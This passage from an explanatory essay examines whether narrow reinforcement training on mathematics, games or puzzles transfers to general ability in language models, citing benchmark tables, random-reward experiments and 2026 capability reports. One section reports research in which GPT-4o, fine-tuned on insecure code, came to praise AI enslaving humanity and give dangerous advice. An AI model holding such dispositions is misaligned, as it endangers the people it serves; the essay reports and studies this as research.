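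| Test, with scores before and after mathematics training (%) | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
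| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up statements) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The same practice problems don't have the same effect on every model. Of the 14 tests outside mathematics that Cheng and colleagues used, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Gemma also gained very little at mathematics, so there was less to transfer.

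### Why the studies disagree

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*, which compared 18 published models with the versions developers had trained them from. On average, the models had gained 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they were trained on and lost 3.19 points in others.

Results varied widely around these averages. Three of the models were networks of different sizes trained to program by the same method. Outside programming, the smallest gained 2.6 points, the middle one lost 23.3 and the largest gained 24.3. Eight of the 18 models got worse at the subjects they practised. A model that hasn't improved at its own subject has no improvement to transfer, so the comparison is a weaker test of transfer than it appears.

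Hu and colleagues' own experiment is better controlled. They trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, programming, or knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine. No copy made a statistically significant gain outside its own area. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. But a Llama model from Meta given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. The 1.4-point gain is small but statistically significant, so their conclusion that the choice of model makes no difference is a little too strong.

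Differences between the starting models probably explain some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to imitate the reasoning of a much larger one, while Huan and colleagues began with one that had mostly learned to predict text. Hu's model had therefore already made most of the easy gains. Hu and colleagues also tested law, medicine and finance, where answers often depend on knowledge that practising algebra would not teach. Among the published models, those that had practised mathematics or programming improved in both areas but lost 0.3 points on knowledge-heavy tests.

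More recent experiments make transfer look common but uneven. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with mathematics problems raised a model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 24.4 points from 58.5%, although the training contained almost no programming. On MATH500, a mathematics test, fewer than 2% of the base model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format, so better formatting can't explain much of the gain on that test. But training on ordinary chat produced a MATH500 score of 79.2%, almost as high as the 79.8% from training on mathematics, so the model probably didn't learn much mathematics from either kind of training.

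*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller Qwen model, which gained about 20 points on MATH500 whichever subject it practised. Its scores on logic and puzzles barely changed unless it practised logic or puzzles. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. It calculates a guaranteed minimum score for each combination of practised and tested subject, and finds improvement in nine of the twelve cases where the two differ. Mathematics was the best subject to practise but the hardest to improve by practising something else. Perhaps the models in the two studies differed in how much mathematics they could already do.

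### Poker and puzzles

Games resemble the hominin case more than mathematics problems do, because they involve a few simple tasks and a rival who keeps improving. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play against themselves at Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck. Each player puts in a chip, receives a card and decides whether to bet. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.4% on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning, up from 34.0%. Adding noughts and crosses and a simple trading game to the training raised the average only to 44.5%.

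Training on a three-card game produced a remarkable nine-point gain. Liu and colleagues looked through the models' written reasoning and found that habits from the games, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values, reappeared in mathematics. Training against a fixed opponent worked less well than self-play.

But the gain depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points from the three games. Octothinker-8B-Base, a version of Llama with extra training on mathematical text, gained 8.0. One would expect this difference if poker mainly teaches a model to use mathematical knowledge it already has.

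Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *GameSmith* whether more games would help. They had an AI system invent 26 new games, checked that the code matched the rules, and added variations in rules, board size and notation. A small Qwen model then learned by imitating a larger model's play. Before this training, it averaged 45.5% on 13 tests.

| What the small model imitated, with the same amount of training | Average afterwards |
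|---|---|
| The larger model playing three games | 60.6% |
| The larger model solving reasoning problems that were not games | 60.8% |
| The larger model playing games from 29 families | 62.5% |

The benefit grew with the number of game families, but three games produced 15.1 of the 17 points gained, and training on problems unrelated to games worked just as well. Most of the benefit seems to come from copying how the larger model reasons, regardless of the subject. When the small model then played against itself, its average rose to 64.9%.

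Many of these experiments use Qwen models, so their results might reflect a peculiarity of Qwen. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a different model, OLMo3-7B, only on puzzles in which a solution must satisfy several conditions at once. The share of hard mathematics problems that it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%, although this further training included no mathematics. This is one of the best results for transfer, but the model's earlier training had already included text about mathematics.

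### New ability or old ability?

If further training only brings out what a model learned from text, it isn't evidence that narrow tasks create general ability. Experiments with meaningless rewards provide the most awkward evidence on this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews one in which researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers, so random rewards produced a gain about three-quarters as large. Two other models, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but not Llama.

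One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama could do so for 3.8%. Another is that a technical detail of the training method favours whatever a model already tends to do, and Qwen often reasons in a style like computer code, which works well on mathematics. A third is that strong models benefit more from any training. The question remains open, but all three explanations imply that the model largely had the ability before this training.

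*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. The researchers even replaced the problems with strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers suggest that the instruction can prompt useful behaviour, which some of the random rewards then reinforce.

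Cheng and colleagues tried to measure the difference between old and new ability by letting models attempt each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that it succeeds at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time will almost certainly solve it within 1,024 attempts. Before its mathematics training, Qwen solved 15.7% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition in one attempt and 90% in 1,024. Afterwards it solved 33.5% in one attempt but only 83.3% in 1,024. It had become more reliable, but it no longer solved a few problems that it could once have solved with luck. On BoxNet, a puzzle it rarely solved before training, its score rose for single attempts, and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Training may have widened the range of BoxNet problems it could solve, or it may have made an existing strategy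 common enough to show up.

The researchers explain both outcomes by a shift in which strategies a model prefers. In the simplest version of their theory, with two strategies and one practice problem, the effect on a new problem is

new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the practice problem)ᶜ

where c measures how similar the two problems are to the model. Suppose that training raises the use of a strategy on the practice problem from 30% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 21. On a new problem where the model used to choose evenly, a c of 0.5 raises the strategy's share to about 82%. That helps if the strategy suits the new problem and hurts if it doesn't, so the same training can improve programming and damage the use of software tools.

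The theory is simplified, but the models' answers fit it fairly well. Over 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy the original model had not used for that question. Sixteen answers per question are too few to show that those strategies were new to the model.

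The gains are still real. A person who starts checking her work gets better at many things, even if she always knew how to check it. But these experiments are poor evidence that narrow tasks create general ability, because the models had already been trained on a broad range of material before the narrow training began.

Transfer is still more common in these models than psychologists would expect from the evidence on far transfer in people. This may be because reinforcement learning changes how a model approaches any problem, such as how long it reasons before answering. Most adults already have such habits, and chess lessons don't change them much.

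### Bad behaviour can spread too

Narrow training can have wide effects without adding any ability. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained no opinions, but afterwards the model sometimes praised the idea of AI enslaving humanity or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests in the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model's behaviour therefore depended on what the code implied about its writer's intentions as well as on the code itself.

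Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that such effects are broad, but that models behave much worse on some questions than on others. The model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted on which questions it would behave badly. The results in mathematics also depended on the starting model.

Yudkowsky might reasonably count these experiments in his favour, because they show that abilities and dispositions that look separate to people can be connected inside a network. This is close to what he told Ngo about theorems and handaxes. But GPT-4o had been trained on a vast amount of text about criminals, programmers and evil computers before it was fine-tuned on insecure code. The connection could come from that text rather than from anything the tasks have in common.

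### Open problems and ordinary work

The most impressive achievements of AI in 2026 come from broad training. In November 2026, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in topology. OpenAI has also announced results on long-standing problems in cryptography and complexity theory. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics.

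ARC-AGI-3 tests general ability more directly. It puts a system into small, unfamiliar game worlds, where it must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for that model. It quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model acted more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Learning an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a person does is a real sign of generality, but the score depends a good deal on the test set-up. The foundation verified a score of 100% for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% in the standard one.

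The same generation of models does much worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models reached 65% of what that standard required. Epoch tested newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt.

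Ability also varies within a single line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
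| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | Not given | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | Not given | 25% |

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he argues that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He calls this combination "Jagged AGI".

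None of these results can show whether narrow tasks produce general ability, because all the models learned from very broad data. GPT-6 Astra combines pretraining with reinforcement learning, and OpenAI promotes it for uses ranging from web browsing to science. The models' unevenness is still evidence about how general ability develops under broad training. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for those benchmarks. Easily graded tasks also suit reinforcement learning. If a model is strongest on such tasks, much of its skill probably comes from practice in each area rather than from one general method that works equally well everywhere.

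People's abilities are uneven too, since they recognize faces much more easily than they do arithmetic. A general learner can be especially good at whatever its training rewarded, so uneven performance alone doesn't show that a model has only a collection of separate skills. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that it has more than such a collection.

### Yudkowsky's shallow theorem-prover

In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky made an exception to his view that hard mathematics draws on deep, widely useful patterns of thought. He imagined a case in which proving a single theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, would save the world. He said it might then be possible to build a "shallow mind" that found the proof by memorising a great many shallow patterns from self-play. It would understand mathematics less deeply than people do, but make up for this with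 a huge memory and a very long search. He wasn't sure this would work, but thought it was consistent with his model of intelligence.

Because of this exception, one spectacular proof would be little evidence that a system can think generally. But the results of 2026 span number theory, topology, cryptography and complexity, and include some problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Memorised patterns and long searches explain all of these results less easily than they explain one proof, though a large enough memory might be sufficient. Nobody can yet look inside such a model and determine how deep its understanding goes.

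The systems also differ from the one he imagined, which learned only proofs, and from the one Ngo was thinking of, which might understand mathematics better than people do and perhaps nothing else. GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing mathematical problems, and it also writes software and operates a computer. This fits Yudkowsky's view that such abilities tend to come together, but OpenAI deliberately trained it for all of them, so it would have the same combination even if the abilities were separate. To find out whether learning mathematics also produces the other abilities, someone would have to train a system from scratch on only mathematics until it could prove theorems of this difficulty, and then see how quickly it learned to do something else.
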